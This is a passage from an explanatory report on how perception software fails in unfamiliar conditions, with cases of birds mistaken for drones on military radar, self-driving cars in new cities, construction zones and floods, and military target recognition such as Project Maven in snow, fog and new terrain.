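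A second check helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first check's errors. Suppose the radar points a camera at the source of each alarm, and the camera software confirms 95 percent of drones but only 5 percent of birds. One of the 20 false alarms would remain, and about half of the confirmed alarms would be real. Fog or darkness could remove this advantage. Checking the same radar track twice helps less, because a gull that flies like a drone may still do so ten seconds later.

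Ahmad and colleagues recommend that the software report a confidence score for each possible label instead of just the most likely label. An operator could then send a camera to check a doubtful target and reserve stronger measures, such as closing an airport, for targets with more evidence. As with self-driving cars, this approach works only if the scores are low when the software is wrong.

### False alarms in Poland

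On Sunday, 6 September 2026, Polish military radars recorded what seemed to be an unidentified object entering the country from the direction of Belarus. The military sent a helicopter to look and began checking the radar records, partly to see whether the weather could have caused the signal (Cygan, 2026, *Wojsko Polskie postawione na nogi przez stado ptaków. Nowy komunikat*). Authorities closed part of the airspace around Lublin airport. They also paused traffic at Rzeszów, a major logistics hub in the south-east, to leave room for military aircraft, according to ta3's *Mysleli si, že je to útok z Východu* (2026).

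The object was a large flock of birds. The first radar readings came shortly after noon and the checks ended a few minutes after 14:00, so the alert lasted no more than about two hours. Nasz Dziennik's *DORSZ* (2026) reports that the all-clear came about an hour after the military's first public message. Flights at Rzeszów then resumed, according to B.T.'s *Mistænkt krænkelse af polsk luftrum viste sig at være fugle* (2026). ta3's headline mentions combat aircraft, but the article describes only the helicopter.

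The military did not explain why the radar showed a flock as an intruder, but the likely cause resembles the problem nuTonomy had. A radar beam one degree wide is nearly 900 metres across at a distance of 50 kilometres, so a whole flock can fit inside it and return a single echo. A hundred birds, each with a radar cross-section of 0.01 square metres, together return on average as much energy as one object of 1 square metre, about the radar cross-section of a light aircraft. A rule that ignores small echoes would therefore discard a lone bird but keep the flock.

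Poland had a similar alert a year earlier, on 13 September 2025. Radar operators reported what appeared to be drones crossing from the direction of Ukraine. The military scrambled fighter jets, and Lublin airport closed during the alert, which lasted about two hours, according to The Washington Times (2025). The search did not confirm an intrusion. Officers later suggested that the weather might have caused the readings but did not establish this, so the alert is weaker evidence about perception than the 2026 alert, for which the military named a cause.

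### False alarms in South Korea and Latvia

South Korea's false alarm followed a failure to stop real drones. On 26 December 2022, five North Korean drones crossed the border. The South Korean military sent about 20 aircraft and fired around 100 rounds but shot none of them down. *South Korea military apologizes for failing to shoot down North's drones* (Kim, 2022) reports that a senior officer apologised the next day and admitted that the military lacked the means to detect and strike small drones with wingspans under 3 metres.

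On the day of that apology, the military detected another suspicious track near Ganghwa, an island county close to the border. It followed the track from about 1 p.m. to 4 p.m. and sent fighter jets and army aircraft, according to Jang in *North Drone Sparks Military Response as 'Bird Flock' Takes Flight (Update)*. Local authorities texted residents an emergency alert about a drone. The military later concluded that it had been tracking a flock of birds. It had broadcast no warnings and fired no warning shots, as Cho also notes in *Flock of birds flying near Seongmo Island mistaken for UAV*.

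Jets took off again that night and woke people around Incheon at about 12:40 a.m. This time the pilot found what appeared to be a balloon. In *Military Dispatches Fighter Jets at Bird Flock, Mistakes 'Pungseon' for Drone*, Yang attributes the quick reactions to public criticism of the earlier failure.

Latvia had the same experience on 17 September 2024. Fighter jets took off after the military detected an object near the Belarusian border, in the Krāslava region, but found nothing. Later that day, officials identified the object as a flock of migrating birds, according to EurAsian Times' *Credited With Destroying F-35A & F-35B Stealth Fighters, NATO Scrambles Jets*. A Russian military drone had crashed in eastern Latvia earlier that month.

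The South Korean alarms came within two days of a real incursion, the 2025 Polish alert within three and the Latvian one within about ten. One explanation is that commanders respond to weaker evidence after they have missed a drone or narrowly stopped one. Deep Cuts' *A Three Body Problem*, a policy brief on Russian air incursions, warns that political tension and media attention increase the pressure to act on a faulty assessment. But journalists also pay more attention to false alarms after a real attack. Militaries presumably dismiss many flocks without launching anything, and those cases rarely become public, so these incidents can't show how often birds cause alarms.

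People decided how to respond to each of these alerts, and none of them opened fire. Near El Paso, Texas, however, US personnel shot at a balloon. The Polish and South Korean commanders had one to three hours to check the radar data and send someone to look, but a base under attack might have far less time. A drone first detected 2 kilometres away and flying at 20 metres a second would arrive in 100 seconds, and the network that Tong and colleagues tested would need the first 10 seconds to label it.

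## Streets that differ from the training data or the map

NuTonomy's earlier tests in Singapore had not prepared its car for Boston's gulls. A new city can also cause errors because its vehicles and signs may look different from those in the training data, and the same markings may have another meaning. A car can encounter unfamiliar conditions in its home city too, because a street the company has already mapped can change overnight.

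In all these cases it helps to distinguish errors in perception from later errors in prediction or planning, because they need different repairs. If a car enters a closed lane because its software didn't detect the cones, the error was in perception. If the software detected the cones and the car drove between them anyway, the error was in prediction or planning. A bystander can't tell which happened.

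### Cars of a different size

In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (2020), Wang, Chen and colleagues trained lidar detectors on one public dataset and tested them on others. The German dataset, KITTI, comes from clear daylight drives around Karlsruhe. Waymo's comes from Phoenix, San Francisco and Mountain View. A detector trained on Waymo's data had an average precision of 85.3 percent on unobstructed cars within 30 metres in Waymo's scenes, while the same design trained on KITTI had 11.9 percent.

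Such a low score suggests that the German-trained detector missed most American cars, but mainly it drew boxes of the wrong size. The test counts a car as found only if the predicted box overlaps the true one by more than 70 percent. The overlap is the volume that the boxes share, divided by the total volume that they cover together. The best-selling vehicle in the United States, Ford's F-series pickup, is about a metre longer than Germany's, the Volkswagen Golf. Suppose the detector draws a Golf-sized box, 4.3 metres long, 1.8 wide and 1.5 high, inside a pickup that measures 5.3 by 2.0 by 1.9. The overlap is

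(4.3 × 1.8 × 1.5) / (5.3 × 2.0 × 1.9) = 11.6 / 20.1 ≈ 0.58

The detector has found the pickup, but the test counts this as a missed object and a false detection. Without the height, the overlap is 0.73, which passes. This is consistent with the German-trained detector's score of 45.2 percent when Wang and colleagues compared the boxes only from above.

A lidar normally records only the near sides of a vehicle, so the detector has to estimate the far end from the cars in its training data. A car following a pickup can brake safely without knowing exactly where the pickup's front is. An estimate that is a metre too short matters more when the car overtakes and has to judge whether there is room to pull in ahead.

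To check that size was the main problem, Wang and colleagues gave each detected car its true dimensions and left the box's position and direction alone. The score rose from 11.9 to 77.1 percent. A car on the road doesn't know those dimensions, but it is easy to find the average size of cars in a country from registration or sales data. The researchers used averages as follows:

1. They subtracted the average car size in the training data from the average in the new place.
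2. They enlarged or shrank every labelled car in the training scenes by the difference, and stretched or squeezed the lidar points inside it to fit.
3. They trained the detector further on these altered scenes.

The table compares this with other corrections, in both directions.

| Detector | Germany to US (Waymo data) | US (Waymo data) to Germany |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 11.9% | 13.1% |
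| Size difference added to the finished boxes | 16.2% | 3.9% |
| Further training on resized cars | 53.3% | 48.7% |
| Further training on ten labelled local scenes | 70.9% | 67.0% |
| Trained on local data from the start | 85.3% | 82.5% |

Adding the size difference to the detector's finished boxes worked badly because the detector had already partly adjusted them, so the correction overshot. Training on resized cars recovered a little over half of the lost accuracy without any labelled scenes from the new country.

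Geography explains only part of the loss, because the datasets were also recorded with different lidars. Waymo's lidar recorded about ten times as many points per car as the one used for nuScenes, the Boston and Singapore dataset. When Wang and colleagues tested the German-trained detector on nuScenes, resizing raised its score only from 13.3 to 23.9 percent, and even a detector trained on nuScenes reached 38.1 percent. They tested only car detection, and their detectors are now old. Developers of military recognition models face a similar loss when they move a model to new terrain.

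### From Boston to Singapore

More recent studies test whole driving systems. An end-to-end model is a neural network that turns sensor data directly into a planned path. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) trained one such model, SparseDrive, only on the Boston part of nuScenes and tested it in three districts of Singapore. The study also tried test-time adaptation, in which the model keeps adjusting to the new scenes during use.

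Path error in the table is the average distance between the planned path and the one the human driver took. The second figure in each cell is the result with adaptation.

| Place | Path error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 m | 0.01% |
| Holland Village | 1.32 m / 1.25 m | 0.51% / 0.47% |
| One-North | 1.06 m / 0.90 m | 0.45% / 0.25% |
| Queenstown | 1.08 m / 0.98 m | 0.10% / 0.06% |

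The path error roughly doubled in Singapore, and adaptation removed between a tenth and about a third of the increase. The collision rates don't show that the model is 50 times as dangerous in Holland Village. NuScenes is a set of recordings, so a "collision" means that the planned path would have crossed the recorded position of another road user. The standard test set also has only about 6,000 frames, and 0.01 percent of that is less than one frame.

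The experiment also can't distinguish perception errors from planning errors. People drive on the left in Singapore, so a model trained in Boston could detect every vehicle correctly and still plan a path on the wrong side of the road.

*RoCA* (2025) tested the same move with a different model. Its method adds a Gaussian process, a statistical technique that makes predictions from similar training examples. With this addition and no data from Singapore, the model had a collision rate of 0.211 percent, less than half the original model's rate.

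*CityGen* (2026) points out that the usual nuScenes test hides this problem because it trains and evaluates models on both Singapore and Boston. *CityGen* instead trains models on all the Singapore scenes and tests them on all the Boston ones. It evaluates detection, segmentation (labelling the parts of a scene, such as road and pavement) and planning separately, which makes it easier to tell where performance begins to drop.

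### Local rules, markings and habits

A yellow line down the middle of an American road separates traffic travelling in opposite directions. In Britain and Singapore, a yellow line along the kerb restricts parking. Software trained in one country might detect the line correctly in another but misinterpret it.

Tesla had this kind of trouble in China. In late February 2025, it released an update there that let its driver-assistance system steer through city streets under the driver's supervision. Press reports and drivers' videos soon showed cars entering bus and bicycle lanes, turning from the wrong lane and running red lights.

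Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had told investors a month earlier that China did not let the company send its driving video abroad and that the US government did not let it train the software in China. Tesla had instead used a simulator and publicly available videos of Chinese streets. Musk said bus lanes were one of the hardest problems, because cars may use them only at certain hours.

The videos showed what the cars did but not what their software had detected. A Tesla in a bus lane may have failed to recognise the characters painted on the road, or it may have recognised them and applied the wrong hours. The cause is just as unclear when a car runs a red light. A collection of striking clips also cannot show how often the errors occurred.

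Unwritten rules cause trouble even within one country. *If self-driving cars want to transform cities*, a 2018 article, describes what nuTonomy and another start-up, Optimus Ride, found in Boston. Some streets in South Boston were extremely narrow, while others had a lane and a half in each direction. Cars sometimes travelled unusually close together or outside the standard lane boundaries, and drivers double-parked without hazard lights. A self-driving car may detect a double-parked vehicle correctly but be unable to predict whether it will move off in a second or stay for half an hour.

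Local drivers also make the "Boston left", a left turn in front of oncoming traffic. Kris Carter, who oversaw the city's testing programme, said that autonomous cars had difficulty judging when to make the turn and would be very conservative. This is mainly a failure of decision-making rather than perception. A car that waits for a legal gap breaks no rule, but drivers behind it may not expect it to wait.

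### Comparing the street with the map

A stored map gives a car local knowledge before it arrives. It typically holds a 3D model of fixed surfaces, such as kerbs, poles and walls, along with the position of each lane, stop line and sign. A common way to use it is as follows:

1. The car makes a rough estimate of its position from satellite navigation and the movement of its wheels.
2. The software works out what the sensors should detect from there, such as a kerb 1.8 metres to the right, a pole 12 metres ahead and a lane line 1.5 metres to the left.
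3. It compares these predictions with the live readings and shifts the estimated position until as many features as possible match.
4. It treats any remaining mismatch as a sensor error or a change in the street.

If every feature appears 40 centimetres to the left of its position on the map, the car's estimate of its own position is probably wrong. If the kerb and the pole match the map but the lane line is more than a metre out of place, a road crew has probably repainted it.

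One mismatch is weak evidence of a change, for the same reason that most drone alarms are birds. Suppose one stretch of road in 1,000 has closed since the company mapped it. The software reports a closure on 95 percent of the closed stretches and, by mistake, on 1 percent of the open ones. After one report, the probability that the road is closed is

(0.001 × 0.95) / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 9 percent

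A second, independent report would raise the probability to about 90 percent, but a car travelling at 105 kilometres an hour covers 29 metres for every second it waits for that report. The designers have to give the map enough weight that the car doesn't brake for a stray cone, but not so much that it drives into closures.

Once the software detects that the map is out of date, the car can navigate by its live sensors, slow down, contact a remote employee for help or stop. It can also report the change so the company can correct the map for the whole fleet.

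A closed motorway lane is a difficult case because the barriers, overhead signs and painted lines still match the map, and only the cones and temporary signs are new. On a road with a 65 mph limit, US guidance allows about 40 metres between cones along a closed lane. Software that groups nearby lidar points would list each cone as a small separate object, with plenty of room to drive between them. The software therefore has to infer that the cones form a barrier, as well as detect them.

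### Waymo's freeway closures

Waymo's cars have repeatedly driven into closed lanes. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, describes 13 cases from the spring. On 11 and 19 April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones because, according to the report, they failed to recognise the signs. Road crews had planned these closures in advance, so Waymo could in principle have added them to its maps.

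On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. According to the report, the software may have given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, which is a decision-making failure, or failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The report doesn't give the number of cars affected by each cause.

Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips and recalled 3,871 vehicles. New software, installed between 16 and 29 June, recognized construction zones better and gave them more weight relative to other hazards. It also slowed the car whenever it detected that the car might be in a construction zone. Waymo changed how it identified planned closures and enabled remote staff to assist more. Freeway trips began to resume on 25 June.

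Closed-lane incidents continued after the changes. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. It is impossible to tell whether the June update reduced the rate without knowing the number of freeway miles driven in each period.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard", according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The department cited three cars that had entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. It also cited a car that briefly used the shoulder of Interstate 280 the next day while trying to get past a police traffic break, in which patrol cars slow or hold back the vehicles behind them.

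No map could have shown that police operation. The car tried to go around the patrol cars, so it had probably detected them but failed to treat them as an instruction to stay back. The cause of the Burlingame incident is less clear because neither the department nor Waymo has published what the cars' software detected.

Waymo said that the construction-zone encounters had caused no collisions or injuries, and it paused driverless freeway trips in its other markets too. It often cites a crash record much better than that of human drivers, but this did not persuade the department. Potter explains in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and respond to them, so a better detector alone would not be enough.

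### The 2026 recalls

At least four of Waymo's recalls in 2026 concern changed or unusual road conditions.

| Month | Vehicles | What the cars did | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 3,791 | Slowed for flooded lanes but did not stop | Deciding |
| June | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones | Seeing in Phoenix, unclear in the Bay Area |
| November | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | Unclear |
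| November | 4,488 | Did not stay stopped for police hand signals | Probably deciding |

Rivers reports that Waymo had fixed the hand-signal problem before it filed the recall. The phrase "stay stopped" suggests the cars had reacted to something at first and then moved off too soon. As of 30 November, Waymo had no final fix for the closed lanes and was keeping the cars off freeways as an interim remedy.

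### Flooded streets

The flood recall followed an incident on 20 April involving an unoccupied car on a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Of the four recalls, this is the clearest failure of decision-making.

The decision is difficult because lidar detects still water poorly and a camera records only the surface, so a harmless puddle and a deep flood can look similar. The car may have detected the water without being able to measure its depth well.

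On the same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. It was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report in May.

Floods stopped some Waymo cars in San Francisco on November 18, 2026. Water spouted from manholes on Oak Street and covered two lanes. A Waymo stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few lanes that other drivers could still use (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*). A second car was disabled at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*). Waymo said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand. It suspended service at about 11 a.m. By then, several robotaxis had caused traffic jams because they could not get through flooded streets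 (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

Unlike the car in April, the car on Oak Street stopped, evidently because it had detected an obstacle. This protected the car but left it unable to continue. A human driver might have reversed or followed the vehicles that were getting through. Stopping is usually safer than driving into deep water, but it can be dangerous if the car blocks an ambulance.

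Waymo took its cars off the streets before the next storm. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, announced on 22 November that the company had agreed to pause service from the following day, ahead of heavy rain and unusually high tides (St. Clair (2026), in *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*).

### How well the remedies work

Training on local data has the best evidence. Besides the large gain from ten scenes, Wang and colleagues found that 20 labelled German scenes let detectors trained on two American datasets match one trained from scratch on 500 German scenes. This is encouraging for companies that can collect data freely, which Tesla could not do in China. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) adds that recording human drivers in every new city is slow and expensive, and that this is one reason self-driving services expand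 city by city. It proposes a way to adapt a driving model without such recordings.

Simulation could help a model handle a city missing from its training data. CityGen's method generates artificial images in the style of the new city, trains a model on them, and then trains it on real images from the original city. The artificial images can prepare a detector for unfamiliar buildings and road surfaces, but it can't learn a bus lane's hours from them unless someone has put that rule into the simulation.

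It seems obvious that a model trained in many cities should cope better with a new one, but the evidence is mixed. Wang and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison of detectors on nearby cars in Waymo's data:

| Training data | Places | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Lyft | Palo Alto | 64.7% |
| Argoverse | Miami and Pittsburgh | 40.2% |
| nuScenes | Boston and Singapore | 36.7% |
| KITTI | Karlsruhe | 11.9% |

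The best detector was trained in a single city, Palo Alto, which is next to Mountain View, where Waymo recorded some of its test scenes. Similarity to the test location apparently mattered more than variety in the training data. The lidars also differed, so the comparison is not a fair test of training on many cities. A better test would use the same sensors everywhere, add training cities one at a time, and measure performance in a city left out of the training data.

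Some problems are easier to fix by repairing the street than by changing the vehicle. Optimus Ride told Boston officials that worn lane markings made it hard for its cars to determine their position, and that new paint helped. The company gave no measurements, but clear markings also help human drivers.

Waymo relies heavily on staged launches. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes trials on closed courses followed by phased testing on public roads. This limits the number of people at risk while the company looks for local problems, but it works less well against changes that come after the launch. The first six cars in the construction recall were in Phoenix, where Waymo has run driverless cars longer than anywhere else. They had trouble with a closure that appeared after the company had tested the road.

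## Target recognition in weapons in snow, fog and new terrain

Automatic target recognition software finds and labels military targets in sensor data. An army may have to use it in a country and season for which it has hardly any pictures, whereas Waymo can spend months mapping a city before it carries passengers there. Most of the public evidence on how the software performs in snow and new terrain comes from one American programme, Project Maven.

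The US Defense Department started Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. The programme has since grown into the Maven Smart System, which puts satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one digital map. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter, describes its successes and failures in her 2026 book *Project Maven*. The book and her interviews are the main public sources on the software's accuracy, because the military publishes very few test results.

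### How the software finds a target

Older target recognition software compared sensor readings with stored signatures and worked badly in conditions its designers had not planned for. Pierson (2026), in *Sensing the Threat*, recalls that the software of the 1980s and 1990s was sensitive to weather, lighting and terrain. She is a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which interprets satellite images for the US government. Maven instead uses neural networks trained on labelled images, much like a car's object detector, and their problems differ with each type of sensor.

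The network examines each frame of drone video separately. If it detects a lorry in 80 percent of frames, then at 30 frames a second the box around the lorry will be missing from six frames every second. Manson tells Hendrix in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026) that this flicker distracted Maven's first operators, in Somalia, and that they quickly stopped using the software. A tracker can fill the gaps, as it does in a car, but it may also keep a false detection on the screen for longer.

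In a satellite image where each pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground, a tank hull 7 metres long and 3.6 metres wide fills only about 23 by 12 pixels. That may be enough to tell a tank from a lorry, and Pierson says intelligence analysts often need no more than that. An attack can require finer distinctions, such as telling a T-72 from the T-90 that Russia later developed from it. Software can also find changes by comparing a new image with an older one, but a night of snow changes almost every pixel.

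A tank's infrared image depends on the time of day, the weather and how recently the crew ran the engine. A tank that has been parked in snow for two days may be nearly as cold as the field around it.

Synthetic-aperture radar combines the echoes that an aircraft or satellite collects along its path into a detailed image. It works at night and through cloud. But a tank appears as a cluster of bright points from its corners and edges, and the pattern changes with even a small change in viewing angle. The recognition software therefore needs examples from many angles. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* says radar and infrared both let Maven see through clouds. Radar can, but thick cloud blocks infrared as well as visible light.

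The same article describes the resulting map, which shows possible targets outlined in yellow and friendly forces, schools and hospitals outlined in blue. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, people can then check the labels the software has assigned.

### Why the training data are scarce and one-sided

Training a single Maven algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book. Such images are harder to collect for military targets than for street scenes, because a car company can send out more cars to photograph cyclists, but nobody can drive around a Russian missile battery in winter and photograph it from every side.

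The military's imagery is mostly of one kind. Maven's early video came from Somalia, Iraq and Afghanistan because American drones flew there. Manson told The Wire China that older footage was sitting in cupboards and that the team could not get it to work with current systems. When Maven's staff wanted data for an algorithm to find submarines, they discovered that the US Navy's submarine-hunting aircraft wiped their hard drives after every mission.

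Labelling caused more trouble. The first labellers were volunteers from the armed services. Their work was inconsistent, and some got so fed up that they wrote swear words on the images. Commercial firms took over, with mixed results. NGA now has a labelling contract worth $700 million.

Pierson notes that secrecy adds to the shortage by splitting the images among organisations and security levels. Developers also need negative examples, pictures of things that resemble a target but aren't one. Developers of driving software get these on every trip, but an archive analysts built by saving pictures of tanks may contain few farm vehicles. An enemy can also change its equipment and camouflage after the model is trained, while approval procedures keep the old model in use.

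Artificial images could fill some gaps. But in Mohamed and Huang's driving tests, they helped much less with real fog than results from simulated fog suggested, so it would be risky to assume that artificial images of snow prepare a weapon for real snow.

### From desert to jungle to snow

Maven's first algorithms made mistakes even in the places their data came from. In Somalia in 2017 they labelled clouds as flying school buses, and in Afghanistan the next year they labelled trees as people and rocks as buildings. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), another review of Manson's book, reports that more than half of the early detections were wrong.

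The software also found people whom analysts had missed or were slow to notice. During one raid, it detected someone hiding in bushes. An analyst once took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd who had walked into the area of a planned drone strike. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it found him in less than a second. These cases show why soldiers kept using it, but they don't establish its false-alarm rate at the same settings.

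Some of Maven's models were succeeding 70 percent of the time in Afghanistan by the time the system moved to the Philippines, where the rate fell to 30 percent. People there stood in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground, and Manson told The Wire China that the objects were different too. Wang and colleagues saw a similar loss when they moved car detectors between countries, and traced it mainly to differences in vehicle size. No published test of Maven separates the effect of the jungle from that of the new objects.

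The algorithms did even worse in Ukraine. When Russia invaded in February 2022, they failed to recognise objects in snow, and detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 percent. They also couldn't distinguish an intact tank from one whose turret had been blown off. Armies use such images to judge whether an attack has worked. If the software labels a destroyed tank as intact, someone may fire at it again, and software that wasn't trained on images of wrecks may not detect the tank at all.

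The Americans collected more satellite images and had their suppliers, including Microsoft and Amazon, retrain the algorithms, sometimes overnight. Many of the training examples came from the column of Russian tanks stuck on the road to Kyiv. The algorithms' scores recovered, though Manson doesn't say by how much. By May, according to Kraus, the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps was frequently sending Ukraine the locations of possible targets, with a record of 267 in one day.

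This is good evidence that retraining on local images works, but it isn't a clean test of snow because the snow had melted by May, and some of the improvement may have come from the change in weather.

Long after Maven arrived in Ukraine, it was still producing ten incorrect detections per square kilometre, according to *Point, click, destroy*. Suppose it searches a 20-by-20-kilometre area containing 100 tanks and finds 60 of them. At ten per square kilometre, it would also produce 4,000 false detections, so only about 1.5 percent of its detections would be real tanks. An analyst could dismiss many of the false detections at a glance, and some may have been real vehicles with the wrong label.

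### Sixty percent of what?

The best-known figures come from Manson's February 2024 Bloomberg article, *AI Warfare Is Already Here*. Soldiers in XVIII Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time. Maven's rate was about 60 percent and dropped to about 30 percent in snow.

Later accounts differ on what these numbers cover. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, writes that the 60 percent applied to tanks in good weather. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* describes it as a success rate for objects in general. Neither gives the number of images, the type of sensor, the confidence threshold or the depth of the snow.

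A test on a small number of images can be badly off by chance. If Maven identified 30 tanks out of 50, its true recognition rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46 to 74 percent. If it identified 300 out of 500, the range would shrink to between 56 and 64 percent.

It is also unclear what "correctly identify" means. If 30 percent is the recall, Maven missed 70 of every 100 tanks in the snow. If it is the precision, 70 of every 100 objects that Maven labeled as tanks were something else, and such an error could put a snow-covered tractor on a target list. An army would need different precautions against each kind of error.

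Manson told The Wire China that Maven's staff had struggled to compare the algorithms with people because they had no baseline for human performance. The 84 percent figure for people is therefore a rare measurement. The accounts that repeat it give no matching figure for soldiers in snow, though people also find white-covered tanks harder to identify. The figures show that Maven lost about half its accuracy in snow, but not whether its disadvantage compared with people grew.

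Accounts from 2026 give no newer percentages. Pierson considers computer vision mature and blames institutions for its slow adoption. She mainly discusses software that detects changes and follows vehicles and ships over large areas, where a mistake can waste an analyst's time, and she accepts that targeting needs finer labels and constant retraining. Manson is more doubtful, and told The Wire China that even after an enormous effort to collect pictures of Chinese ships, the accuracy of the algorithms was "not where anyone would want it to be".

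Retraining is at least faster than it was. ExecutiveGov's *Army Deploys AI to Identify Tanks in Next-Gen C2 Prototype Experiments* quotes the commander of the US 4th Infantry Division as saying his soldiers had spent a week training their models to recognise tanks. That is a short time to train a new model, but a long time for an army that has just come under attack.

### Wrong three times in four, and 90 percent confident

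An experiment by the US Air Force shows how far a program's confidence can exceed its accuracy.

In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target recognition program. The program had worked well on data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile from a slanting angle. The testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. The program was right about 25 percent of the time, but its confidence was 90 percent, according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*.

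About 75 of every 100 answers were wrong, compared with about 10 if the confidence scores had been accurate. Raising the confidence threshold to 80 percent would have removed few of those errors, because the wrong answers also had high scores. An operator who saw "90 percent" beside each missile would have had no reason to check the answers.

This test is an example of distribution shift with no weather involved. The missiles were in plain view, but the program still failed, and its scores gave no warning. The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so it isn't possible to tell which change caused the failure. Simpson blamed the training data. His 25 percent was a rough figure for this test, not a measure of the accuracy of American weapons.

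### Infrared and laser guidance

A weapon can also lose a target that a person has identified correctly. Shortly after sunrise and around sunset, a parked tank and the ground beneath it can briefly be the same temperature, so the tank fades from a heat-seeking missile's image.

In fog, a real temperature difference of ΔT shrinks over R metres, by the same one-way formula as for a camera, to

ΔT × exp(−αR)

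Thin haze weakens heat radiation less than it weakens visible light, but dense fog can weaken both by similar amounts. In such fog, with visibility of 100 metres, a missile's seeker that needs an apparent temperature difference of 0.2 degrees would lose a tank 4 degrees warmer than the field at about 100 metres. If the engine were running and part of the tank were 40 degrees warmer than the field, the seeker would lose it at about 177 metres, so a tenfold increase in the temperature difference would add less than 80 metres of range.

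A laser-guided bomb steers towards light reflected from a laser spot that an aircraft or a soldier keeps on the target, so the light needs a clear path both to the target and from the target to the bomb. If cloud lets through 30 percent of the light on each path, the bomb receives 9 percent of the light it would receive in clear air. Cloud can also scatter the beam, so that the seeker detects a bright patch in the wrong place. If cloud hides the target after the bomb is released, the crew may not be able to guide it at all.

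The 1991 Gulf War tested both methods in unusually bad weather. The Pentagon's 1992 report to Congress estimated that low cloud and poor visibility cancelled about 15 percent of planned attack flights in the first ten days. In 1997 the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reviewed the air campaign and found that cloud, rain, fog, smoke and even high humidity seriously degraded infrared, television and laser systems. Some pilots could not tell whether a target was a tank or a lorry, or whether it had already been destroyed. Three decades later, Maven's algorithms had the same trouble with Russian wrecks.

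The audit also shows that a reported success rate can leave out the effect of weather. The Air Force had reported that its F-117 stealth bombers hit their targets with 80 percent of their bombs. The auditors put the rate at between 55 and 80 percent of the bombs dropped. But crews released a bomb in only about 75 percent of planned attacks, and cloud often hid the target in the rest. The success rate for planned attacks was therefore 41 to 60 percent. This lower range is more useful to a commander planning future attacks because it accounts for those that cloud may prevent.

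Sensors have improved a great deal since these wartime results, but the US dealt with cloud mainly by using a different kind of guidance. Satellite-guided bombs, which came into use in the late 1990s, steer to a set of coordinates and don't need to detect the target.

They can't detect a mistake in the coordinates either. In 2026 an American Tomahawk cruise missile struck a girls' school in Minab, Iran, and killed 175 people. According to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), a preliminary Pentagon investigation found that the building had once belonged to the military base next door and was fenced off from it sometime between 2013 and 2016. US military intelligence had missed the change. The error came from an out-of-date record, like an old street map in a robotaxi, rather than from a failure to recognise a building.

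### Missiles that compare the ground with a stored map

Before satellite navigation, cruise missiles found their way by comparing the land below with stored data. Tomahawks used two such methods in 1991. Similar methods are useful again because jamming can block satellite signals. By 2024, some of Ukraine's long-range attack drones carried stored satellite and terrain data for this reason.

Terrain matching uses height. The missile measures a row of ground heights with a radar altimeter and looks for the most similar row on its map:

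| | Heights in metres | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Measured | 112, 118, 131, 124, 110 | – |
| Stored, track A | 110, 119, 130, 126, 111 | 1.4 m |
| Stored, track B | 118, 112, 115, 121, 124 | 9.0 m |

The missile's software selects track A as the best match for its readings of the ground. An even layer of snow does little harm, since it raises all the readings by about the same amount and the software can subtract the average. Drifts that fill a gully are worse because they change the shape of the ground. Flat country is worse still because, if every stored track varies by only a metre or two, measurement error can make the wrong one the best match. This made it hard to plan routes over much of the Iraqi desert in 1991.

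Scene matching uses a camera and is more precise, so Tomahawks relied on it close to the target. The missile turns each picture of the ground into a pattern of light and dark squares and slides it across a stored pattern to find the best fit. In a pattern of 100 squares, for example, perhaps 95 would match at the correct position if the weather were the same as in the original photograph, while about 50 would match by chance at a wrong position.

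Now suppose snow turns dark roofs and fields white, and the correct position matches only 60 squares. If the squares were independent, a wrong position would match at least 60 about 3 percent of the time. Among 400 possible positions, about 11 wrong ones would match at least as well as the correct one. Bombing can have the same effect, because it removes the buildings that the missile uses as landmarks.

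Planners can choose landmarks that change little with the seasons, such as the edge of a large lake before it freezes, or store separate images for winter. Software can also reject a match when no position fits clearly better than the others. The missile then continues on its previous position estimate, which gets less accurate the farther it flies.

### Fog over the front in Ukraine

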